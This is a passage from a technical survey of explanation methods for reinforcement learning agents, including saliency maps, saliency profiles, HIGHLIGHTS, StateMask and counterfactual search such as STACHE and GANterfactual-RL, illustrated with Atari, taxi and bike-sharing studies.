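Beechey and colleagues know that unused features can receive credit, and they report this for the vehicle that follows arrows, where the arrow and the distance printed on the sign get equal scores. They defend the choice by arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. They add that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so guaranteeing a zero for unused features matters less than it seems. They attribute the opposing view, that a feature the model never uses should score zero as it does in the middle row, to Sundararajan and Najmi and to Janzing and colleagues.

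The two sides are measuring different things. Scores from matching states measure how well a feature predicts what the policy will do, and the obstacle predicts this very well. Scores from independent draws come closer to measuring which features the policy uses, but they require running it on an obstacle with an unlit lamp, a state it may never have encountered. Independent draws are the better evidence of what the policy relies on if the environment could produce that state; otherwise, neither score is strong evidence. A large gap between the two scores shows that the features are correlated in the data and that the policy needs to be tested in a state where they conflict.

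The same difficulty arises with pictures, as Atrey and colleagues pointed out for blurred and masked game screens. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) both use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. Both papers concern image models rather than reinforcement learning. For a policy, filling the gap this way could hide what the analyst is looking for. A generator trained on the invented car's camera images would replace the missing lamp with a lit one, because every logged image with an obstacle has a lit lamp. The lamp policy would still brake, so the lamp would score 0. Some medical studies avoid this problem by specifying the replacement, for example healthy tissue in place of a lesion. The equivalent for the car is to paint in an unlit lamp.

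Shapley values can also be approximated by querying the policy only on states that occur, rather than on altered inputs. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) do this by training two networks. The first learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from states in which some features are blank. Several states can look alike once features are blank, so the network learns to output the average of their action probabilities, which is the value v(C) that the formula needs. The second network learns to output the Shapley values directly. Beechey and Şimşek prove that each network, if flexible enough and perfectly trained, gives exact answers, but only for states that the policy visits. The bottom row of the table would not change.

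### Comparing the methods

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) was the first systematic comparison of these methods on reinforcement learning agents. It compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games, played by agents that output Q-values. Two were the blur method and SARFA, and the other three, occlusion, RISE and LIME, came from image classification. Occlusion slides a plain square across the screen and records the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers the screen with many random masks and averages the results. LIME, the method in the loan example, here hides random combinations of regions.

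Their first measure tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and checked whether the map changed. The blur method's maps changed little when they randomized the output layer, though that layer has the most direct influence on the action. Replacing the blur with black circles barely helped. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, largely fixed the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of scores that add up changes over all actions.

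The second measure, the insertion metric, starts from a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the agent's output should rise quickly, so the score is the area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. Huber and colleagues covered the screen with either black pixels or random noise. They measured the Q-value to capture the agent's estimate of the state, and the chosen action's Q-value minus the average over all actions to capture its preference for that action.

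Huber, Limmer and André (2021) concluded in an earlier version of the paper that no method suits every situation. SARFA worked best for explaining the preference between actions, while occlusion and RISE were better for explaining the value of the state. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures. The difference between action preference and state value was visible in the maps. The other methods regularly highlighted the on-screen score, which is a good guide to how well the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did.

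The ranking depended strongly on the colour used for covering. These are the insertion scores for the value of the state in Frostbite:

| Map | Tested on a black screen | Tested on random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random map | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Maps made with black squares score ten times higher than a random map in one test and lower than it in the other, and the pattern is reversed for grey squares. Each map is therefore a good guide to the agent's sensitivity to one kind of damage. The winning scores are also suspiciously high. Huber and colleagues divided the agent's outputs by the Q-value of the real screen, so every curve ends at 1. An average of 5.65 means that the agent gave partly covered screens far higher values than the real one, which can happen when a network receives images unlike those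 it trained on. A practical check is to compute a map with two different replacements and distrust any region that is salient in only one.

Patch size also matters. When Huber and colleagues occluded the input with black squares, their combined tuning score fell from 6.76 for squares one pixel wide to 2.33 at two pixels and −0.06 at four, while the time per map fell from 10.9 seconds to 2.8 and then 0.7. For the blur method, a radius of 2 pixels scored best and 7 scored worst, but 9 scored better than 4. Their final comparison included only settings that took at most three seconds per map, so the published ranking partly reflects that time limit.

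A patch that covers both the ball and the paddle gives them a single score, so the reader cannot tell which one mattered. A patch much smaller than a pedestrian may leave her recognisable, so she scores close to zero even if the policy would brake for her. The analyst can usually detect either error by repeating the map with a different patch size and checking whether the ranking of objects changes. Removing whole objects avoids having to choose a patch size, but large objects still tend to score higher because removing them alters more pixels. Beylier and colleagues note that saliency scores are sensitive to size, colour and edges, and recommend comparing agents on the same frames so that differences between their maps reflect the agents rather than the frames.

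### Learned masks

More recent work trains a second network to choose which pixels to keep. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, objected that scoring patches separately ignores how they work together: if you keep only the pixels that the blur method marks as salient, the policy often does something else. Their system, VisionMask, produces one mask for each available action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pixels outside the mask take on a background value. Training adjusts the masks to meet three demands:

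- the policy should still choose its original action when it receives only the pixels in that action's mask, and the masks for other actions should not lead to it;
- the pixels left over should give the policy no reason to prefer any action, so its probabilities should be equal;
- the mask should be small.

The general idea is to preserve the policy's whole distribution over actions, but the first requirement is only that the chosen action stay the same. With VisionMask's masks, the policy kept its action on between 88% and 99.6% of frames across six environments. With the blur method's maps as masks, it did so on 17% of frames in Super Mario Bros and 93% in a highway simulator. The comparison favours VisionMask because Zuo and colleagues trained it for almost exactly this test, whereas the blur method's scores were never meant to serve as masks. VisionMask also led in all six environments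 on the insertion metric, which is somewhat fairer. RISE scored higher than SARFA on insertion in four of the six, so SARFA's earlier success did not carry over.

Training VisionMask requires gradients that pass through the policy, so the policy's owner must train it or give someone else access to the weights. Once trained, VisionMask needs only the policy's input and chosen action. Its results still depend on what replaces the masked pixels. In Super Mario Bros, filling them with black instead of the background lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.9%, but lowered the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7.

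The demand for equal probabilities assumes that a policy without information has no preference, but the invented car coasts nine times out of ten when there is no obstacle and no lamp. The demands can also conflict. Under the policy that brakes for either input, a mask containing only the lamp preserves the braking and is as small as possible, but the leftover obstacle still makes the car brake, so satisfying the second demand would mean including both. Which mask the reader sees then depends on how heavily the training penalises size, and a mask that shows only the lamp would wrongly suggest that the car ignores obstacles. Running the policy on the leftover pixels would reveal the error, because the car would still brake with probability 0.9.

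## Condensing many states into one summary

Each heatmap covers one frame, and an Atari agent acts on thousands of frames in a game. Someone who publishes three heatmaps has picked them out of thousands, usually because they seemed to show something. Beylier and colleagues say this is how saliency is normally used in reinforcement learning, with a person interpreting a trained agent's strategy from a few isolated frames. The interpretation can easily confirm what the person already believed, since nobody sees the frames that don't fit.

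Even a single frame can have very different heatmaps. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) used relevance propagation to make two heatmaps of the same Pac-Man screen for the same agent. The first passed relevance back through every neuron that contributed positively, and it highlighted a large part of the maze. The second followed only the largest contributor through the convolutional layers, and it highlighted the area around the player. You would conclude from the first map that the agent takes in almost the whole board, and from the second that it watches its immediate surroundings.

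An analyst can condense the evidence by reducing each of many states to a few numbers, as in a saliency profile, or by selecting a few moments and showing those states in full.

### How to build a saliency profile

Beylier and colleagues build their profiles in five steps:

1. List the objects of interest and label the pixels, or other input numbers, that belong to each. For moving objects in Atari games, the labels come from coordinates in the console's memory.
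2. Collect a fixed set of frames. Theirs had 50, taken from ten trained and ten untrained agents. Every listed object had to be present, and no two could overlap.
3. Compute a saliency map for each frame and add up the scores within each object.
4. Average the totals over all the frames.
5. Repeat this at intervals during training, always with the same frames.

Because the frames never change, any change in the profile must come from the network's weights.

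In the main version, which uses relevance propagation, the score of an object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ R(k) · R(o | k)

Here N is the number of frames x, and k runs over the most relevant neurons in the last hidden layer. R(k) is neuron k's relevance to the output, and R(o | k) is the relevance that reaches the object's pixels when the calculation starts from that neuron alone.

The analyst also has to decide whether to scale each frame's scores before averaging. Suppose the ball scores 8 and the paddle 2 in one frame, and the ball scores 20 and the paddle 80 in another. Adding the raw scores gives the ball 28 out of 110, or 25%. Converting each frame to percentages first gives the ball 80% and 20%, which average to 50%. Both figures are valid, but the raw total depends mostly on the frames with the largest scores.

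Beylier and colleagues preferred relevance propagation, which requires internals, because its maps concentrate on objects. In a version of Pong, gradients and blurring put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. The team repeated key results with gradients, with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. The blur method normally needs only outputs, but the team measured changes in the last hidden layer, so their version needed internals too. An outsider with only query access would have to measure changes in the outputs instead.

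Huber, Weitz and colleagues applied the weight-randomising test to their relevance propagation maps and found that the maps depended too little on the fully connected layers, the final layers, which turn image features into action values. As a result, the maps hardly distinguish one action from another. Beylier and colleagues used the same propagation rule for those layers in their Atari agents, so their profiles are better evidence of which objects affect the network than of which action each object favours.

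### Breakout, Pong and a simulated arm

The first case study compared four training algorithms, with ten agents each. DQN and QR-DQN learn values for actions and reuse stored experience, while A2C and PPO learn action probabilities from fresh experience. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, saliency shifted in a similar way early in training for all four algorithms. It moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle before the agents' results improved noticeably.

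The algorithms then diverged. DQN and QR-DQN agents ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20% for A2C and PPO. Game scores did not reveal this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached around 400 points. (DQN reached about 200.)

To find out whether the difference mattered, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

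Δr = (reward with recoloured bricks − normal reward) / normal reward

Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN agents, an almost complete failure, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is good evidence that the DQN-type agents rely on how the bricks look. It doesn't show what they use the bricks for, and an unfamiliar shade might disrupt how the network processes the whole screen.

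The researchers traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, which stores the past experience that DQN-type agents learn from. Enlarging the buffer raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. All four saliency methods showed the high share for bricks, although SmoothGrad also inflated the share for A2C and PPO.

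Profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers used a test that compares distances between profiles within and across groups, and scores the separation from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Scores across the four games ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, each with a p-value of 0.01, the smallest possible with the 99 random reshufflings they used.

For the second study, the researchers built three variants of Pong: one with a single ball, one with a second ball that carried no reward, and one in which the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost a point for missing it. Agents in the first two variants put more saliency on the original ball, while agents in the third put more on the added one. With 50 agents per variant, the separation between the two-ball variants was 0.97. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials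 in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with more saliency, though those trained with the unrewarded ball sometimes went for that one.

Beylier and colleagues conclude that the reward shaped the agents' saliency. However, their appendix shows that the reward was not the only difference in the third variant, because the added ball also passed through the opponent's paddle. They checked for an effect of colour by swapping the balls' colours in training, and the pattern held. But this was a weak test, because the agents saw greyscale images, in which the two colours become similar greys (236 and about 226 on a scale of 0 to 255).

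The third study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The policy controlling the arm received camera images and proprioception, which is information about the body, such as joint angles and forces. In one task, the arm reached for a joystick and parked a remote-controlled car. Saliency on proprioception rose while the reward depended mainly on reaching, and saliency on vision rose once the reward depended on parking.

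In the other task, the arm pressed whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. Proprioception received more saliency than vision, and the researchers suspected that the agents had learned where the buttons were and no longer needed to see them. They trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random. The buttons received significantly more saliency in these agents than in ten agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009). With gradient maps, the average difference was in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

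This is the weakest of the three results. The agents trained with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, so they had barely learned the task, and their profile may be typical of unfinished training. The two sets of agents also came from different environments. A direct test would move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and check whether they reach for the old positions.

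### What labels and averages hide

A profile omits anything without a label. Suppose someone profiles the invented car with the lamp policy but labels only the obstacle and the road markings. The lamp's saliency then counts as background. If a little of it spills onto the obstacle, which is close by in the image, the obstacle could end up with 100% of the labelled saliency. Reporting the background's share alongside the profile would reveal the omission. Similar spillage may have occurred in the Pong variants, where gradients and blurring gave the on-screen score a larger share than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the agent's paddle leaked onto the score display when the paddle came near the top wall.

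A Pong policy might depend on the distance between the ball and paddle, or on the ball's speed, but relations like these have no pixels to label, so the profile would divide that dependence between the two objects. The level of detail also affects which labelling errors do the most damage. In tests with deliberate errors, profiles with a few large objects degraded most when an object was missing, while profiles with many small parts degraded most when labels were swapped.

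Profiles have the same bias towards large objects as single maps. In one experiment, a bigger ball had a higher share even before training. The bricks' 60% share therefore does not show that bricks matter more to a DQN agent than the ball does. Comparing it with A2C's 20% is sounder, because both agents saw the same bricks in the same frames.

Averaging can make different policies look the same. Consider a hypothetical car that responds only to the obstacle by day and only to the lamp by night. If half the frames come from each period, its profile is 50% each, the same as that of a policy that gives both equal weight in every frame. With signed scores, a feature that encourages braking in half the frames and discourages it in the rest can average out to zero. Reporting the spread across frames helps, as does making separate profiles for situations that plausibly differ.

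The choice of frames also affects the average. Requiring every object to be present means each Space Invaders frame has a shot in flight. Forbidding overlaps may remove the moments when a ball touches a paddle. Beylier and colleagues compared their fixed frames with fresh ones in Breakout and got the same final pattern, although some shares differed in size during training.

### Selecting moments with HIGHLIGHTS

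A profile contains no behaviour, so it cannot show a reader what the agent does when a ghost corners it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people short clips of important moments, much as sports scouts watch selected plays. They define the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The program runs the agent through simulated episodes, 50 in the experiments, and computes this score at every step. It keeps a list of five clips and replaces the lowest-scoring one with a new clip when a state scores higher. Each clip has 40 states, ten of which come after the important one, and the program waits 50 steps before considering another. Viewers can watch the summary without access to the Q-values used to make it.

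The most important states in a game are often similar, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV diversifies the summary by comparing each new state with the most similar clip on the list instead of the lowest-scoring one. Suppose the list holds two escapes from ghosts, scoring 9 and 8, and a power pellet scoring 5. A third escape scores 7. HIGHLIGHTS would drop the pellet to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the third escape with one of the first two and reject it because it scores lower, so the pellet would stay.

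The formula can also pick states where the agent's actual choice hardly matters. These Q-values are invented:

| Q-values of the three actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 2 | 8 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 10, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 10, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS ranks the top row first, although choosing between the two best actions there makes no difference to the expected return. The middle row is a better test of skill because only one action is good. The top row is still useful to someone who wants to know whether the agent avoids a disaster. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem and note that it grows with the number of possible actions, because a competent agent would never consider the worst one. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a related system that selects states in which one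 action is worth much more than the others, and proposes further criteria that do not depend on the gap in value.

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them. HIGHLIGHTS led to more correct choices than random clips did, though the advantage was statistically significant only for the 400- and 2,000-episode agents. Clips from the start of the game misled people about the best agent, possibly because it took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped participants tell the two weaker agents apart. Its summary of the weakest agent included a clip of Pac-Man being eaten, which many participants mentioned. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy.

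HIGHLIGHTS is still used for comparison, for instance in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025), but its clips are more useful for some purposes than others. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the formula picked states in which Pac-Man was right beside food or close to a ghost, which are not necessarily the states the agent is working towards. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that two agents can behave alike in their most important states and still differ greatly in ability, so a viewer comparing them would do better to see the states where they disagree.

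A more serious limitation is that importance depends on the agent's own Q-values. If a car had never learned to avoid pedestrians, its Q-values for braking and coasting would be almost equal when someone stepped into the road, so HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the moment a buyer most needs to see. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help if at least one of them had learned to avoid pedestrians.

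Policies that output only probabilities have no Q-values to compare. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a version of state importance that uses the scores a policy gives to each action. When those scores are probabilities, they measure how strongly the policy prefers an action, not how much the action matters. The invented car brakes with probability 0.9 for an obstacle and coasts with probability 0.9 on an empty road. The gap between the action probabilities is 0.8 in both states, so this score would rank the states equally.

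### Scoring moments by the final reward

Another approach measures how much each step affects the result of the whole episode. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this from logs of states, actions and rewards, without querying the policy. It trains a model to predict an episode's final reward. A recurrent network first encodes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs, then captures similarities between steps and between episodes. Finally, a linear formula combines the steps into a prediction, and its weights serve as importance scores.

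The standard version has one weight per position in the episode, so step 80 has the same importance in every game. The similarities between steps can adapt these scores to a particular game. A bigger concern is that a step may predict the result without causing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. It may already have been too late to save the point, and the mistake could have come earlier.

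*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network that decides at each step whether to let the agent act or to replace its action with a different one chosen at random. This network is trained to randomise as many steps as it can while keeping the agent's expected total reward as close to normal as possible. The steps it leaves alone are the important ones. In Pong, a few random moves do no harm while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, but they can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. The method needs an environment to run the agent in and query access to its actions, but not its Q-values or weights.

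Over ten games, the randomised agents' total reward differed from the original by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. Because StateMask uses only the total, errors can cancel. If randomising one good move and one blunder leaves the total unchanged, both may seem unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Both groups evaluated their methods by replaying an episode up to an important stretch, forcing random actions during it, and letting the agent finish. Guo and colleagues score the result as

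log(l / T) − log(d / d_max)

where l is the length of the stretch, T the length of the episode, d the size of the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, an invented stretch covering 10% of an episode that changes the reward by half the maximum scores −1.6. A stretch twice as long with the same effect scores −0.9.

In three games, EDGE did better than several other models fitted to logs. StateMask later did better than EDGE in all ten games in its own evaluation, with a large advantage in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu, where episodes are long. The test favours StateMask because it closely resembles StateMask's training on the effects of random actions. The comparison also does not settle how StateMask compares with HIGHLIGHTS. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS for a baseline that ranks states by their value V(s), but the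 HIGHLIGHTS formula uses the gap between Q-values.

In a survey of 41 people about a near-optimal agent, 71% said the steps StateMask highlighted matched their intuition better than those highlighted by other methods. The survey measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Users sometimes want to explain an outcome other than the final reward. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) notes that EDGE is limited to the final reward, and presents a method that scores actions by their effect on other conditions the user can specify, but this method requires the environment's transition probabilities.

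Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *CARL* (2025) resampled the actions of an agent that answers questions by searching for information, in 294 states, to see how much the reward varied. The choice of action had almost no effect on the reward in more than half of the states, but the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4 in around 10% of them. The agent's choices were less predictable in the states that mattered more, so a score that treats a strong preference for one action as a sign of importance would tend to pick the wrong states.

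| Method | What the analyst needs | What makes a moment important |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | Q-values and simulated episodes | A large gap between the best and worst actions |
| EDGE | Logs with final rewards | It helps to predict the final reward |
| StateMask | Queries and a running environment | Random actions there change the final reward |
| Resampling, as in *CARL* | Queries and a way to restart from a given state | The policy's own alternatives lead to different rewards |

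### Choosing a summary and reporting variation

A profile suits questions about inputs, such as whether a new training method has made agents more sensitive to the bricks, while clips suit questions about behaviour, such as whether the car slows down in time. Gajcin and Dusparic classify saliency maps as explanations for developers and experts, and summaries of behaviour as suitable for everyone.

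Clips have the same limitation as logs, because every clip of the invented car braking shows both the obstacle and the lit lamp. An analyst could distinguish the lamp policy from the obstacle policy with a profile made by removing each of them separately, but that profile would not show whether the car stopped in time. Analysts can combine the two methods by selecting important moments and computing a profile for those alone, which keeps uneventful stretches from dominating the average. They can also overlay a raw heatmap on each clip, though Huber, Weitz and colleagues found mixed benefits for users.

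Either summary can vary with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Two agents trained with the same algorithm may reach the same score but learn different things, so how far a result about the algorithm generalises depends on the number of separately trained agents. Ten agents with 50 frames each provide 500 measurements but only ten independent cases. Treating the frames as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

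An average over seeds may also not match any individual agent. If five hypothetical agents put 10% of their saliency on the bricks and five put 70%, the mean is 40%, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. A plot with one dot per agent would show the two groups. The report should also give the number of agents behind each figure. Beylier and colleagues used ten per algorithm for their main Atari results, five to check other saliency methods and three for the buffer experiment. For the arm's training curves, they report three agents in the text but ten in the figure's caption.

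Some of the variation comes from the explanation method. StateMask's network has its own random seed, so two runs on the same agent may rank its steps differently. Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests with three seeds for that reason. Anyone explaining a deployed policy should make the profile or clips from that policy, repeat the analysis with different seeds and frames, and use other trained agents only to show how typical the policy is.

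## Finding counterfactuals and fitting a simple stand-in

A counterfactual gives a state in which the invented car would have coasted instead of braking, which neither a clip of the braking nor a saliency profile provides. It should change the original state as little as possible. Once a query has confirmed the counterfactual, we know how the policy acts in that one state. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the policy, and it offers a hypothesis about how the policy acts in every state.

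### Exact search with STACHE

Elashkin and Grumberg's method, STACHE, searches outwards from a single state. In the taxi task, each state combines four variables, or factors: the taxi's row and column on a 5-by-5 grid, the passenger's location (one of four stops, or in the taxi) and the destination (one of four stops). There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 combinations.

The analyst labels each factor as numerical or categorical. The distance between two states s and s′ is then

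d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + c

where the sum runs over the numerical factors and c is the number of categorical factors that differ. Moving the taxi two cells costs 2, and changing the destination costs 1 whichever stop replaces it. Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is 1. The search has five steps:

1. Put the original state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
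3. If the action matches the original one, add the state to the "robustness region" and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action differs, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
5. When the queue is empty, keep the recorded counterfactuals that are closest to the original state.

The robustness region is therefore the connected set of states around the original in which the policy's action stays the same. It excludes any state with the same action that the search could reach only by passing through states with a different action.

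The result is exact because every answer comes from the policy itself and the search cannot miss the nearest counterfactual. Any shortest route to that counterfactual passes through states that are closer to the original. If one of those states were a counterfactual, it would be the nearest one, so they must all belong to the region, and the search passes through them. This assumes that the analyst can query every combination of factor values, because leaving out impossible combinations could block a shortest route.

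STACHE requires a deterministic policy, so for the invented car, take the more probable action as the policy's choice. Starting from a state with both an obstacle and a lit lamp, the search gives these results:

| Policy | Robustness region | Nearest counterfactual | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Obstacle present, lamp on or off | No obstacle, lamp on | 1 |
| Lamp | Lamp on, obstacle present or absent | Obstacle present, lamp off | 1 |
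| Either | Every state with at least one of the two | No obstacle, lamp off | 2 |

The search gives a different result for each of the three policies, even though we couldn't distinguish them using any log. In the last row, it also avoids the problem with removing one input at a time, because it goes on to change both inputs.

The search queries the policy once for each state it visits. In the taxi task, that is at most 500 queries. A policy with ten factors of ten values each has ten billion states, and explaining a decision that holds across a connected tenth of them would take at least a billion queries. Elashkin and Grumberg therefore offer a version that stops once it has found every counterfactual at the smallest distance. This helps only if the nearest counterfactual is close. For a policy with 38 numerical factors, none near the end of its range, there are 76 states at distance 1,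 2,888 at distance 2 and 73,188 at distance 3.

Which change counts as smallest also depends on how the analyst scales the factors. If the invented car's state included the distance to the obstacle in metres, moving the obstacle by 10 metres would count as a change of 10, and switching off the lamp would count as a change of 1. If the distance were measured in units of 10 metres, both changes would count as 1.

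### What the regions showed during training

Elashkin and Grumberg compared taxi policies at three stages of training. The table gives the action and the size of the robustness region for the two states they analysed in detail.

| State | Untrained | Half-trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger's stop | North, into a wall; 9 states | Pick up; 3 states | Pick up; 3 states |
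| Taxi has to drive to the passenger | Not given | North, away from the passenger; 1 state | South; 125 states |

In the first state, the untrained policy's region included seemingly unrelated states, and small changes led to arbitrary actions. The three states in the trained policies' regions differed only in the destination, which doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. In the second state, the region grew to a quarter of all combinations. The fully trained policy kept driving south for many different passenger locations and destinations.

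Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions are smaller for actions that need precision and larger for general navigation. This is plausible, but two states are weak evidence for it. If it holds, the size of a region cannot show whether a decision is sound. In a second environment, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal, they found a state where the agent moved forward but the region contained only two states, which they took as a sign of brittleness. The small region could equally mean that the action needed precision, as with the pick-up. To tell which, someone has to look at the neighbouring states and judge what the policy should do there. Elashkin and Grumberg also found cases in which the agent would turn into a wall if it faced another way, which is much better evidence of a fault than a small region.

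### Generating counterfactual images

This kind of search does not suit policies that take pixels as input. The number of possible pixel combinations is far too large, and the smallest change that flips the action may be a set of scattered adjustments too small to see. Researchers have instead trained generative models to generate a realistic screen on which the agent would act differently.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, split an Atari agent's network into the earlier layers, which turn a frame into 256 numbers, and the last layer, which turns those numbers into action probabilities. Their method looks for the smallest change to a compressed version of the 256 numbers that makes the agent prefer a chosen action. A generator then draws a new frame from the resulting action probabilities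 and an encoding of the original frame. They trained the encoding to leave out anything that would reveal the agent's action, so the generator has to get that information from the probabilities. The method requires access to the agent's internals, so an outsider would need the owner to run it.

The generated counterfactuals helped people find a planted fault. One of two Space Invaders agents could not see its own ship, and the ship never moved in the counterfactuals for that agent. After watching videos of both agents, 17 of 30 participants identified the faulty one, and 27 did after seeing the counterfactuals. Another 30 people saw real frames instead, the closest that Olson and colleagues could find among 25 million. This group's success rate fell from 63% to 47%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The real frames often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways.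 The generated frames had errors too, such as a second submarine in Seaquest, which has only one.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, removed the need for internals. They sorted logged frames by the action the agent took, and treated the job as translation between the groups, much as image software turns a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. Training pushes the generator to meet three demands:

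- the new frame should look like a real one;
- a second network, which learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, should predict the desired action;
- translating the new frame back should recover the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The agent takes no part in this training. When Huber and colleagues gave the finished frames to their agents, the agents chose the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. With Olson and colleagues' method, the figure was 17% to 28%. This is a serious weakness, because a picture captioned "here the agent would go right" is false if the agent would do something else. Anyone with query access can run the policy on each picture and discard those that don't produce the intended action. The check is imperfect for an agent that reads four consecutive frames. Huber and colleagues filled all four places with copies of the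 generated frame, so the input showed no motion.

In a user study, people who saw these counterfactuals scored 1.65 out of 3 on identifying what each Pac-Man agent's strategy depended on, compared with 0.8 for people who saw none. They were no better than the other group at choosing the right agent for a given task.

Even a counterfactual that passes the check supports only a limited claim. In one of the paper's examples, Pac-Man avoids the shortest route to a pill but takes it when a ghost is absent. Huber and colleagues write that the agent "is afraid of the ghost". The pair of frames shows that the ghost affects the choice of direction there, but a policy of luring the ghost away before eating a power pill might produce the same pair.

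### Bicycles and reachable states

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) applied counterfactuals to a more practical task in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. Their policy moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation modelled on New York's sharing scheme. It takes 38 features as input, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and chooses a source, a destination and how many bikes to move. They explained 100 decisions, selected much as HIGHLIGHTS selects clips.

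One study compared a version of GANterfactual-RL for numerical inputs with three variants of RACCER, which looks for a sequence of actions that leads, in the simulator, to a state where the policy acts differently. RACCER prefers sequences that are short, likely under the policy and reliable despite chance events. Two variants search forwards from the current state, while the third, Rewind, goes back several steps and looks for a different sequence of actions from there.

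| Method | Plausible states | Share of features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under a millisecond, after many hours of training |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER, evolutionary search forwards | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER, Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

RACCER's plausibility is perfect by design because it considers only states the simulator produces. The test was also lenient, with three rules such as that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. Nearly a fifth of the generated states still broke at least one rule.

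The third column is more worrying, because even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and the generator changed about 26. A reader told that changing 12 features would have changed the policy's action cannot tell which of them mattered. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

Whether a counterfactual has to be reachable depends on the question. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a state can resemble the original in its features and still be far away in time, which makes it useless to someone who wants to know how to get there. Some features, such as the position of a fixed goal, also cannot change under the environment's rules. These are good reasons to prefer RACCER when someone wants advice or asks what should have happened earlier.

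To test what a policy relies on, an analyst can use any altered state that the environment can produce, even if the agent can't reach it from the present state. In the taxi environment, 404 of the 500 combinations qualify. A taxi's destination may never change during a trip, but another trip can start with a different one, so comparing the two is a fair test. Requiring a path from the present state would rule out that comparison. It would also make it harder to isolate a cause, because customers keep renting bikes and the time of day changes while the agent acts to reach the new state. An analyst who can edit the simulator can avoid this by changing one feature directly.

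### One action or a course of action

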